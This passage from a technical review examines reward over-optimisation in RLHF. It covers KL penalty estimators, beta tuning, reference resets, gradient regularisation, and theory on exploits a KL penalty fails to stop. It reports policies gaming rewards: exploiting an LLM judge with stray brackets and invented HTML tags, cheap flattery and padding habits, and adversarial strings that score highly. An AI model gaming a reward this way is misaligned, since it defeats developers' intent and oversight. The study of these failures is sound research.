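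In a synthetic test, the researchers scored 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy wrong only at the top of its range, where gold reward fell as proxy score rose. When this affected the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n tuned with HedgeTune achieved about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

The more realistic test used a 1.4-billion-parameter model, small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, and the reward model AlpacaRM as the gold standard. For some proxies, 25% of the training labels were wrong. HedgeTune found the peak in cases where gold reward rose and then fell. When the proxy was misleading from the start, the best choice was to keep the reference model unchanged.

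HedgeTune needs gold scores, though only once for each proxy and reference model. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language model acting as judge or from a reward model too expensive for routine use. The labelled responses have to include enough with high proxy scores. When the response with the highest proxy score is picked from n = 100, 63% of the winners come from the top 1% of proxy scores (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), but a random sample of 1,000 responses would include only about ten from that group. Labelling more responses from the top, and correcting for the uneven sampling in the calculation, would make better use of the same number of labels. Wang and colleagues also rely on a small set of gold or automatically checkable answers, which they use to decide how to weight several language models and reward models.

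### Penalising unfamiliar responses

HedgeTune locates the peak but cannot raise it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, try to do so by lowering the reward for responses that look unlike those on which the reward model is reliable. They sample typical responses from the language model and train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on them. The network predicts these features less accurately on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. Training the network doesn't require any correct answers.

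They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and n up to 512. The first benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The others were MATH-500, which has harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. They trained the error predictor only on GSM8K prompts. Each cell gives the peak accuracy and then the accuracy at n = 512, in percent:

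| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised the peak by 3.3 points and removed most of the decline. Yu and colleagues describe the improvement as monotonic in n, but accuracy still dropped 1.5 points from its peak. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar response worked best. This is stronger evidence about the reward model than about the penalty, because with 512 samples to choose from, the reward model found a correct BigBench-Hard answer less than 2% of the time.

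In one of their GSM8K examples, Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah, but the response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 halved David's amount instead. That response was long and looked careful, but its answer was wrong and not in the required format. The penalty moved it from 1st to 996th. In another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct response in the right format from 976th to 1st. Some of the penalty's benefit may therefore come from selecting properly formatted answers, especially if the grader needs the format to find the answer.

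Results also depend on the predictor's training target and size. With a predictor trained to imitate a random network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. A larger predictor matched the features more closely but selected worse answers, apparently because it matched them well on unusual responses too.

Raising the penalty's share of the weight from 40% to 80% also increased GSM8K accuracy at n = 512 from 76.0% to 81.0%. Yu and colleagues expect less reliable reward models to need a larger weight, so a developer would want some correct answers to tune it. The method also penalises anything unfamiliar, including a correct solution reached by an unusual route.

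### Training the reward model differently

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, measured how much unfamiliar responses reduce a reward model's accuracy. They trained reward models on a gold model's preferences and tested how well each one ranked responses to new prompts. For one standard reward model, Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was 0.705 when the responses came from language models represented in the training data, which means it ordered about 85% of pairs correctly. When the responses came from other language models, τ fell to 0.587, or about 79% of pairs. A policy also gradually becomes an unfamiliar model during reinforcement learning, which may be one reason quality falls.

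They trace the problem to the Bradley–Terry loss, which keeps falling as the score gap between the preferred and the rejected response widens. A reward model computes its score by multiplying its final internal features by a set of weights. The size of those weights hardly changed during training, so the gaps widened mainly because the features grew. This growth was uneven, and some unfamiliar responses ended up with extreme features and therefore unreliable scores.

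Their remedy adds the square of the average reward in each training batch to the loss, which pulls the average towards zero. The researchers found that this made the features vary less in size and the reward models agree better with the gold model in all their tests, including the one with unfamiliar responses. It's not obvious why this helps, because adding a constant to every reward changes neither the Bradley–Terry probabilities nor the tilted distribution, and a batch can average zero while containing extreme scores.

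They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against each kind of reward model. Gold reward stalled in the second half of training with the standard reward model but kept rising with the modified one. A stall is weaker evidence than a decline would be, and the experiment doesn't show where gold reward would have peaked for either policy.

With larger reward models and no gold model available, the modification shortened answers by 39%. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for length, rose only from 8.41% to 9.02%. On a benchmark for reward models, the strongest version of the penalty raised accuracy on hard comparisons from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on easy ones from 88.4% to 81.9%, so overall accuracy did not change.

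Others have had less success with this kind of penalty. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, tried a similar penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards zero, but left it out of the default recipe.

A more direct approach is to teach the reward model what to ignore. *reWordBench* (2025) trained reward models to give paraphrases similar scores. This roughly halved the accuracy lost to altered inputs on one set of difficult chat comparisons, and it also helped with alterations other than paraphrasing. When the reward models were used for alignment, a language model judge preferred the outputs obtained with the robust reward model in up to 59% of cases. The improvement did not extend to safety questions, probably because, as the paper notes, the training data contained no explicit safety examples.

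### What to estimate before training and what to measure during it

Before reinforcement learning, a developer can sample from the reference model, score the samples with the proxy, collect gold labels for some of them and plot the best-of-n curve. This takes little compute but covers only short KL distances, about 8 nats even with 8,192 responses per prompt. A peak at 3 nats would show that the proxy is poor, but if the curve is still rising at 8 nats, the developer doesn't know what happens at 50.

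If quality does peak under best-of-n, the proxy score at the peak is probably a better guide to reinforcement learning than the KL divergence, for the reasons given in the previous section. A developer could check quality more often as the policy approaches that score. Testing the proxy on responses from unfamiliar models, as Hong and colleagues did, would also give some idea of how well it will work once the policy has changed.

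During training, only new gold labels or human comparisons can show whether quality is still rising. One check per doubling of KL is probably enough, because the quality curves are flat near the top. Without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so it doubles each time the number of steps grows by about 40%.

The decline is hard to see at first. Suppose a policy's win rate against the starting model peaks at 65%, 15 points above even, then falls as Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula predicts. The win rate would be about 1 point below its peak at twice the peak's KL, and about 6 points below at four times. With 400 comparisons at each check, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so even the 6-point drop could be chance. At four times the peak's KL, the run would have taken about twice as many steps as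 it needed, so there is good reason to save checkpoints along the way.

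## What does a KL penalty do, and how strong should it be?

A developer who knows roughly where quality peaks can stop training there or choose a β that makes the policy settle there. Researchers disagree about whether the two approaches give the same result. The answer seems to depend on the kind of reward and on how the training code computes the penalty.

### A charge on every token

A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token, so the log ratio in the penalty is a sum with one term per token. With β = 0.05, a token with probability 0.6 under the policy and 0.2 under the reference model lowers the penalised reward by 0.05 × log 3, or about 0.055 points. A token with probability 0.1 under the policy and 0.2 under the reference model raises it by about 0.035 points.

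Tokens add nothing to the KL penalty when the policy and the reference model assign them the same probability, so the policy can change a whole answer while being penalised for only one early token. Suppose it learns to always open with "Sorry" where the reference model would do so once in a thousand times. That token adds 6.9 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.35 points at a KL coefficient of 0.05. If the policy then continues the refusal as the reference model would after "Sorry", the remaining tokens add no penalty.

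Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty to keep the text coherent, but also because it acts partly as an entropy bonus and keeps the policy in the range where the reward model's scores are valid.

### Two estimators, two places to put them

Training code estimates KL from sampled tokens, usually with one of two formulas. Let w be a token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The K1 estimator is −log w, the charge described above without the factor β. The K3 estimator is w − 1 − log w. In this example there are only two possible tokens:

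| Token | Policy | Reference | w | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| B | 10% | 50% | 5.00 | −1.61 | 2.39 |
| Average over the policy's tokens | | | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Both estimators average to the true divergence, because w averages to 1 and so adding w − 1 doesn't change the average. K3 is never negative, and it is much less noisy than K1 while the two models are close. If the policy wrote A 60% of the time, the divergence would be 0.020 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.20 for K1 and 0.0055 for K3. At 90%, K3 is no longer less noisy than K1.

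The code can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, as early RLHF projects did. The algorithm then treats each penalty as a fixed number and makes heavily penalised responses less likely. Alternatively, the code can add the estimate to the loss, the function that training minimises. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's probabilities to lower the penalties on the responses it has already sampled. GRPO popularised the second option, using the K3 estimator.

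*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) explains why putting the KL estimate in the reward is not equivalent to putting it in the loss. Changing the policy changes both how likely each response is and the penalty it receives, and the exact gradient of the KL divergence includes both effects. An estimate in the reward captures only the first effect, and one in the loss captures only the second. For K1, the second effect averages to zero, so K1 in the reward gives the right gradient.

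We can check this in the two-token example by calculating how fast the penalty appears to rise as the log odds of A increase. The correct rate is 0.20, and a positive rate means the penalty pushes the probability of A back towards 50%. The last column shows what Shah and colleagues saw when they trained language models.

| Estimator | Placed in | Gradient in the example | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
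| K1 | Reward | 0.20 | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | 0 | Unstable in some runs |
| K3 | Reward | −0.20 | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | 0.40 | Stable |

K3 in the reward pushes the policy in the wrong direction. It penalises B by 2.39 and A by 0.14, so the policy learns to avoid B, which it already produces too rarely. K1 in the loss has no effect on average and only adds noise. K3 in the loss pushes in the right direction but twice as hard as it should in this example, because its gradient is that of the KL divergence with the two models swapped. Using K3 in both the reward and the loss gives the correct value, −0.20 + 0.40 = 0.20.

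Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition maths with an automatic checker, using β values from 0.05 to 1. Every run with K3 in the reward collapsed partly or completely. The runs with K1 in the loss that stayed stable performed about as well as runs without a penalty, as expected from the zero gradient.

Of the two stable options, K1 in the reward gave better models. For Qwen at β = 0.05, it outperformed K3 in the loss by an average of 6% on maths and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology, in relative terms. For Llama, the margins were 16% on maths and 4% on the sciences.

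The researchers conclude that developers should use the unbiased gradient by default. That seems sensible, but some of K1's advantage could come from a weaker penalty. Accuracy fell as β rose, and the same β may restrain the policy more when K3 is in the loss, as it does in the two-token example. Shah and colleagues found that K3 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference model by one measure, the KL divergence with the models swapped, though they say this does not directly explain the difference in performance.

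### Adjusting β to hold a target

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore fixed the divergence and let β vary. After measuring the current KL, their controller computes the relative error

e = (KL − target) / target

limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e.

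Suppose the target KL is 10 nats, the policy is at 14 nats and β is 0.100. The relative error is 0.4, which the controller caps at 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.102. If the policy were at 9 nats, the error would be −0.1 and β would fall by 1% to 0.099. Because no update changes β by more than 2%, doubling it takes 35 updates. A new policy starts at zero nats, so β falls by 2% per update until the policy gets close to the target.

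The researchers used KL targets of 6 nats for vivid descriptions and 10 nats for positive continuations. For summaries, they fixed the penalty coefficient β at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

A controller makes the result less dependent on the reward's scale, because it adjusts β to match. But the developer still has to choose the KL target, and a controller with a target of 10 nats would hold the policy there even if its quality had peaked at 5.

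### PPO's limit on each step

PPO has its own limit on how far the policy moves, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. It compares the policy with the recent copy of itself that wrote the current batch of responses, and removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set factor. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this limit for maths training. Once a token in a good response is 1.28 times as likely as it was under that copy, making it more likely brings no further benefit.

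The next batch comes from the updated policy, so the limit is then measured from that policy. A token that became 1.28 times as likely in each of 20 batches would end up about 139 times as likely as at the start. Unlike the KL penalty, which controls the policy's distance from a fixed model, the limit controls only how fast the policy changes.

In a run of fixed length, though, how fast the model changes affects how far it ends up from the starting model. Gao and colleagues point out that PPO's limit on each update also makes KL from the starting model grow much more slowly. In their experiments, this limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they could not explain why.

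### Is the penalty just early stopping?

Gao and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter policies with several values of β against a proxy reward model of the same size. Gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A larger β made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, so they compare the effect to early stopping.

The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL. This makes sense because the tilted distribution has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same KL, and penalised training moves the policy towards that distribution. Ziegler and colleagues had found that policies trained on 2 million samples fell well short of this maximum, and that longer training mostly closed the gap. In the sweep by Gao and colleagues, the extra proxy reward brought no extra gold reward. This widened the difference between the two rewards, so Gao and colleagues left the penalty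 out of their other runs.

If this result holds generally, no choice of β can raise the peak. The penalty would still be useful, because a policy that settles near its peak is easier to manage than one that passes it. But Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and they tested only one setup.

### Resetting the reference model

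Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that another way of using the penalty does raise gold reward. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts with GRPO, and every 200 steps they replaced the reference model with the current policy. An 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard. It also judged how often each policy's summaries beat the reference summaries:

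| Policy | Before training | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

This is surprising, because in theory resets only weaken the penalty. As an earlier section explained, K rounds of training have the same optimum as a single round with β divided by K. By step 1,200, a run with resets at β = 0.3 and a run with a fixed reference at β = 0.06 had similar proxy rewards, roughly as the theory predicts, but gold reward was much higher with resets. None of the fixed values of β tested matched the resets. Lowering β in stages without moving the reference helped, but not as much.

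The explanation must therefore be the path that training takes. Within each round, proxy reward rose quickly and then levelled off. After that, the gradient shrank and the proxy reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses. Ackermann and colleagues think that training beyond the plateau moves the policy to a flatter region of the reward, where small changes to the model barely change its score, and that the next round benefits from starting there. Longer rounds generally worked better, but they take many more training steps.

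These experiments don't show that resets are safe. Resets remove the tie to the original model, and the gold standard was only another reward model.

### Penalising sharp peaks instead of distance

Ackermann and colleagues then tried to reach flatter regions directly, without any KL penalty. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward. If true quality changes gradually and the proxy gives two nearly identical responses very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. A policy on a flat part of the reward should produce fewer such pairs.

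Gradient regularisation penalises the squared size of the training gradient. In each step, the code computes the gradient, moves the model's parameters slightly along it, recomputes the gradient on the same responses, and uses the difference between the two gradients to correct the update. In one maths experiment, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

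The proof behind the argument assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas a language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens. It also covers only errors that form sharp peaks. A reward model that overrates all long answers could have a broad, flat region of high scores, and gradient regularisation might then steer the policy towards it. The researchers acknowledge the general problem, although they didn't observe it.

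The comparison used general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, with early stopping for every method. GPT-4.1 Nano provided the preferences for training the reward model and also judged the final responses against reference answers.

| Training | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
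| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, training with the KL penalty beat unpenalised training by 4 to 9 points, even though both were stopped early. This seems inconsistent with the idea that the penalty only acts like early stopping. Gao and colleagues' results may differ partly because they used PPO, whose limit on each step was still active when β was zero. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch, so their unpenalised runs had no such limit. An explicit penalty may add little when another restraint is already in place.

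The advantage of gradient regularisation over the KL penalty is less certain. When the researchers repeated the whole 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with new starting models and reward models, the KL penalty's win rates were 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, and gradient regularisation's were 28.3%, 29.2% and 40.2%. Gradient regularisation scored higher each time, but by only 2 to 3 points, far less than the variation between repeats. Resets did best in the repeat with the most accurate reward model, at 42.4%. The KL penalty may also have been at a disadvantage because the code placed it in the loss, the option that performed worse for Shah and colleagues.

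### A reward for formatting

Ackermann and colleagues also trained models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, with an automatic checker. A correct answer earned up to 2 points and separate formatting rules added up to 3 in total, so a perfectly formatted wrong answer could outscore a poorly formatted correct one.

Without regularisation, the 0.5-billion-parameter model got close to the maximum formatting reward but answered fewer questions correctly than the model with gradient regularisation, which formatted slightly worse. An easy part of a reward can thus hold back learning on a harder part. The researchers call this a kind of reward hacking, even though neither part of the reward is flawed in itself. One could equally say that the policy was optimised for the reward as weighted.

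In a second version, they replaced the correctness rule with a small language model as judge. The judge saw the right answer and gave the response a score from 1 to 5. The table shows true accuracy on new problems:

| Training | Rules, 0.5B | Rules, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
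| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Whether a KL penalty helps can depend on the reward. With the rules, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger model succeeded only when the penalty was applied. Without it, the policy learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%.

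These results probably understate what a KL penalty can do, because the researchers reused a conservative β of 0.05 in the maths experiments instead of tuning it. They did not tune the strength of gradient regularisation there either, but they tried two learning rates for it, and the larger one helped.

A better judge is an alternative to stronger regularisation. Training against a 4-billion-parameter judge without regularisation gave about the same accuracy as gradient regularisation with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, and took about as long (88 minutes versus 84).

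### Why some reasoning recipes drop the penalty

Many developers leave the penalty out when an automatic checker supplies the reward. Lu and colleagues say the GRPO variants DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO all removed it because staying close to the reference model might limit reasoning. According to Shah and colleagues, DAPO's developers also wanted to save memory, since the penalty requires running a second model. Ackermann and colleagues report that, among models with detailed training reports from 2025, GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 were trained without the penalty, while Kimi K2 was trained with it. They say developers who keep the penalty do so to keep training stable.

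Other recipes keep the penalty but make it very small. Lu and colleagues used β = 0.001 for their GRPO baseline, following DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the tilted distribution raises the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by 1,000 nats relative to the reference model. At the optimum, such a small penalty does little to preserve the probability of wrong answers, but it still affects how probability is divided among equally good ones.

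The experiments mostly support a weak penalty when the checker is accurate. In the maths runs of Shah and colleagues, a lower β gave higher accuracy, and on a task of predicting what a program does, training without any penalty worked best. The penalty had little to protect against because the checker compared each answer with the known solution.

The exception was asynchronous training, where the policy learns from responses generated by older versions of itself to save time. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way on Countdown, a number puzzle. Training was unstable without a penalty, but β = 0.005 kept it stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. The penalty evidently helps with outdated data even when reward hacking is not a concern.

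Dropping the penalty can also make a model's outputs less varied. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model to find routes through a network of 100 points, rewarding any valid route. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training problems but ended up giving only one route for each. Its accuracy on new problems also began to fall. With a penalty, it still gave several routes but made more mistakes on the training problems.

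This analysis suggests why studies disagree about the penalty. The penalty preserves useful options that the starting model already gives a reasonable probability. But it also keeps a correct step rare if the starting model rarely takes it. A strong starting model therefore benefits more from staying close to its reference than a weak one. The model in this experiment is tiny, so the result illustrates the mechanism but does not show what β to use for a large model.

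Long runs can still collapse, and a very small penalty doesn't seem to prevent it. Lu and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 8,523 maths problems, and their baseline runs collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps. They delayed the collapse without a KL penalty by varying the instructions and rewarding the model for following each format. One prompt, for example, asked for reasoning inside tags, and another asked the model to check its work. One model's accuracy kept improving for more than 2,000 steps. When they removed the format rewards but kept the varied instructions, the model ignored the instructions and training collapsed at about 1,500 steps.

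DAPO without a KL penalty was more accurate on average than GRPO with a small one, for all three models. But DAPO also changed PPO's limit on each step, so the comparison is weak evidence about the penalty's effect.

An automatic checker makes a KL penalty unnecessary only if the checker covers everything the developer cares about, and the two-test checker of Wen and colleagues did not.

### Choosing β in practice

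A simple calculation gives a starting point. If the reward model's scores for the reference model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the tilted distribution has a KL divergence of

σ² / (2β²)

With σ = 1, this is 12.5 nats at β = 0.2, 50 nats at β = 0.1 and 200 nats at β = 0.05. Halving β quadruples the distance. To aim for 10 nats, a developer would set β to about 0.22.

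Real runs usually stop well short of these distances, because training ends first or the policy runs out of higher-scoring responses. Bai and colleagues used a β of 0.001, for which the formula gives 500,000 nats when σ = 1, thousands of times further than their policies usually moved. In such runs, the length of training and the learning rate matter more than β.

Developers therefore mostly choose β by trial and error. Ackermann and colleagues tried 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.1 and 0.15 for the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models on AlpacaFarm, and 0.1 worked best for the larger model. With resets, they needed higher values and searched between 0.2 and 0.5. These values depend on the reward's scale. They also may not transfer to different code, because K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss can restrain the policy by different amounts at the same β.

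The sweep needs a judge other than the proxy, because proxy reward will almost always be highest at the smallest β. Ideally, that judge should also have had no part in producing the training data. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, GPT-4.1 Nano both helped produce the training data and judged the final comparison, so any bias it has could have shaped the reward model and then gone undetected.

Two runs with the same β can end at different KL distances from the starting model, so it helps to save checkpoints from every run and plot the judge's verdicts against KL. If all the runs fall on one curve, as they did for Gao and colleagues, β only affects how far each run moves along it, and the developer can pick the best checkpoint from any run. If one value of β gives better quality at the same KL, it is worth repeating that run with another seed before relying on the result, since the difference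 may be due to chance.

Early stopping is useful at any β, because a penalty that works for most of a run can still let the policy drift past its peak performance. Tracking the size of the gradient takes little compute and may give a warning between checks. In the maths runs with a language model as judge, the gradient grew as the unpenalised policy began to exploit the judge. A steady gradient doesn't rule out reward hacking, though, because the policy could be exploiting a flat error in the reward.

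## Which exploits does a KL penalty fail to stop?

A KL penalty does little to stop exploits that the reference model already produces fairly often. Raising β enough to block them would also block useful behaviours that the reference model produces just as often.

### The KL price of an exploit

Suppose a share p of the reference model's responses flatter the user. Among policies that always flatter, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model keeps those responses in their original proportions and drops all the others. Each remaining response becomes 1/p times as likely, so the KL divergence is log(1/p).

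The table gives three examples. The last is a string from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), found during a search for text that a reward model scores highly.

| What the policy always produces | Probability under the reference model | KL (nats) | Penalty at β = 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common habit | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| A rare habit | 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0.46 |
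| One long, improbable string | about e^−1,340 | 1,340 | 67 |

If the reward has a standard deviation of 1, the common habit is worth adopting once it raises the average score by 0.08, whereas the gibberish string would have to raise it by 67. The penalty therefore blocks gibberish far better than it blocks padding or flattery. A policy can also adopt a habit only partly. Raising flattery from 20% to 60% of responses can add as little as 0.38 nats of KL divergence.

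KL divergence grows slowly with rarity. The rare habit is 2,000 times rarer than the common one but adds less than six times as much divergence. Even an exploit that the reference model produces once in a million responses adds only 13.8 nats. A long random string adds far more because the low probabilities of its many tokens multiply. Repetition adds less, since a language model usually assigns a high probability to another repeat once a text has repeated a phrase several times.

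Labellers often see the exploits that are common in the reference model's samples, so the preference data should teach the reward model to score those exploits low, provided labellers dislike them. When labellers like them, as with long or agreeable answers, collecting more comparisons only reinforces the error.

### Behaviour the reference model can't rule out

The reference model may also give too much probability to things that no person in its training data would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a model that learns by imitation can't avoid this, because it can't be sure what people would do in a new situation.

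Suppose a model that imitates people takes some action 1% of the time, but people never take it. KL(people‖model) is only log(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats, so the model is a good imitation by the usual measure. A policy identical to the model has zero divergence from it and so receives no penalty. But KL(policy‖people) is infinite, because people have zero probability of taking that action.

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator that gives weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, with more weight on simpler ones. One hypothesis is that people act normally until some event that has never happened before, and then do whatever maximises the reward. The training data provide no evidence against this hypothesis because they don't contain the event. If describing the event takes Δ more bits than describing normal behaviour, the imitator must give the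 hypothesis at least 2^−Δ times as much weight as normal behaviour. A policy that acts normally until the event and then maximises reward therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, over its whole lifetime. For Δ = 100 this is 69 nats, much less than the 250 nats that the over-optimised policy of Stiennon and colleagues reached on each short summary.

More training data barely helps. It makes simple unprecedented events scarcer, but extremely slowly.

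Real language models are not ideal imitators, and current policies are too weak to carry out the strategy in the theorem. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of the argument on a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. Mixtral did not readily rule out simple behaviours, and a policy trained with a KL penalty for diverging from it exploited this. They call the result bad but not catastrophic. The full argument also requires policies with near-maximal reward to be simple, which the test doesn't show.

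Researchers have proposed a more cautious reference model that asks for help when it is uncertain. In theory this avoids the problem, but nobody can compute the ideal version, and they had no way to test it.

### Rare, extreme rewards

Kwa and colleagues study a different weakness, which depends on how often the reward model gives extreme scores. A reward distribution has a heavy tail if, as x grows, the chance of a reward above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0, as it does for a power law. Otherwise the tail is light, as it is for a normal distribution.

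If the rewards on the reference model's responses have a heavy tail, a policy can reach any average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. It does this by making responses with rewards above some high threshold t slightly more likely. In the invented example below, the reference model's chance of producing a reward above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case. In both cases, the policy raises that chance to 1/t and keeps the reference model's proportions among the responses above t and among the rest.

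| Threshold t | New share above t | Heavy tail: gain in mean reward | Heavy tail: KL | Light tail: gain in mean reward | Light tail: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.34 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.48 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.50 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

With a heavy-tailed reward, the KL falls towards zero as the threshold rises, while the gain stays at about 1.5 points. Making the new share 100 times larger would raise the gain to about 150 points, and the KL would still vanish at high enough thresholds. With a light-tailed reward, concentrating on extreme rewards uses more KL than necessary. The policy could gain the same single point with a KL of 0.31 nats by shifting probability gradually towards higher rewards across the whole range.

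Kwa and colleagues also prove that with a light tail, a limit on KL limits the gain in reward. For normally distributed rewards, the gain is at most σ√(2·KL), as Aouad and colleagues showed. With a heavy tail, the tilted distribution doesn't exist, because its normalising constant Z is infinite for every β.

If the gold reward has a light tail but the errors make the proxy's tail heavy, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference model can have an enormous proxy reward and no more gold reward than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although a policy this close to the reference model behaves normally almost all the time.

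### When the errors are light-tailed

A contrasting theorem covers the case where the proxy is the gold reward plus an independent error, both have light tails, and the gold reward has no upper limit. The optimal policy's average gold reward then grows without limit as β approaches zero. The factor exp(r/β) splits into one factor for the gold reward and one for the error, and because the two are independent, the tilt raises the gold reward just as it would without any error. The argument needs tails thinner than an exponential, such as normal ones, because with an exponential tail Z becomes infinite once β is small enough.

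Whether the proxy's errors are independent of the gold reward matters as much as how heavy their tails are. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy scores very good and very bad responses exactly but adds large random errors to ordinary ones. These errors have light tails and average zero at every quality level. Yet the highest scores go to ordinary responses with large positive errors, so harder selection can't keep raising the gold reward. They say the gold reward approaches 0 in the limit, but the limit should be 1, the top of the ordinary range, because the best ordinary responses need the smallest errors to reach a given score.

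Kwa and colleagues think gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because the errors depended on quality. They also mention that heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models might have been the cause.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The scores of the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed, as did Pythia's scores of random tokens. Starling's scores of random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor substitute for text from a reference model.

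Sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also used a gradient-guided search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.2377, compared with an average of 0.3329 for ordinary Llama text, and its log probability under Llama was −1,339.70. Suppose a policy writes this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL divergence is about

0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.70) ≈ 13.35 nats

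and its average reward rises by

0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) ≈ 0.019 points.

Kwa and colleagues report a gain of 0.0257, which comes from adding the two scores instead of subtracting them. Both this figure and the correct difference are tiny for 13 nats of KL divergence. Using the string would increase the KL-penalised reward only if β were below about 0.0014 on this reward's scale.

This evidence is reassuring but limited. A sample of 16,000 texts gives little information about responses rarer than one in 16,000, and a training run can sample a million responses. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are also light-tailed but don't prove it, and the study covered only two reward models.

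The theorem shows that harmful policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the last row of the table, the responses the policy relies on occur once in a billion samples, so training would probably never sample one. Kwa and colleagues agree that the outcome depends on training, and think reward and KL would more likely both keep growing. They are more worried about runs that hold KL at a fixed target, as the controller of Ziegler and colleagues does. In such runs, the policy might keep raising its reward by making rare hacks more extreme, while giving up quality to stay within the KL limit. They support this concern with a simple model, not a proof.

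Heavy tails could also come from the task. Financial returns have heavy tails, so an agent rewarded by trading profit would have a heavy-tailed reward even if the profit were measured correctly. Bounding the reward would rule out the failure in the theorem, but the agent would then ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

### The chi-squared penalty

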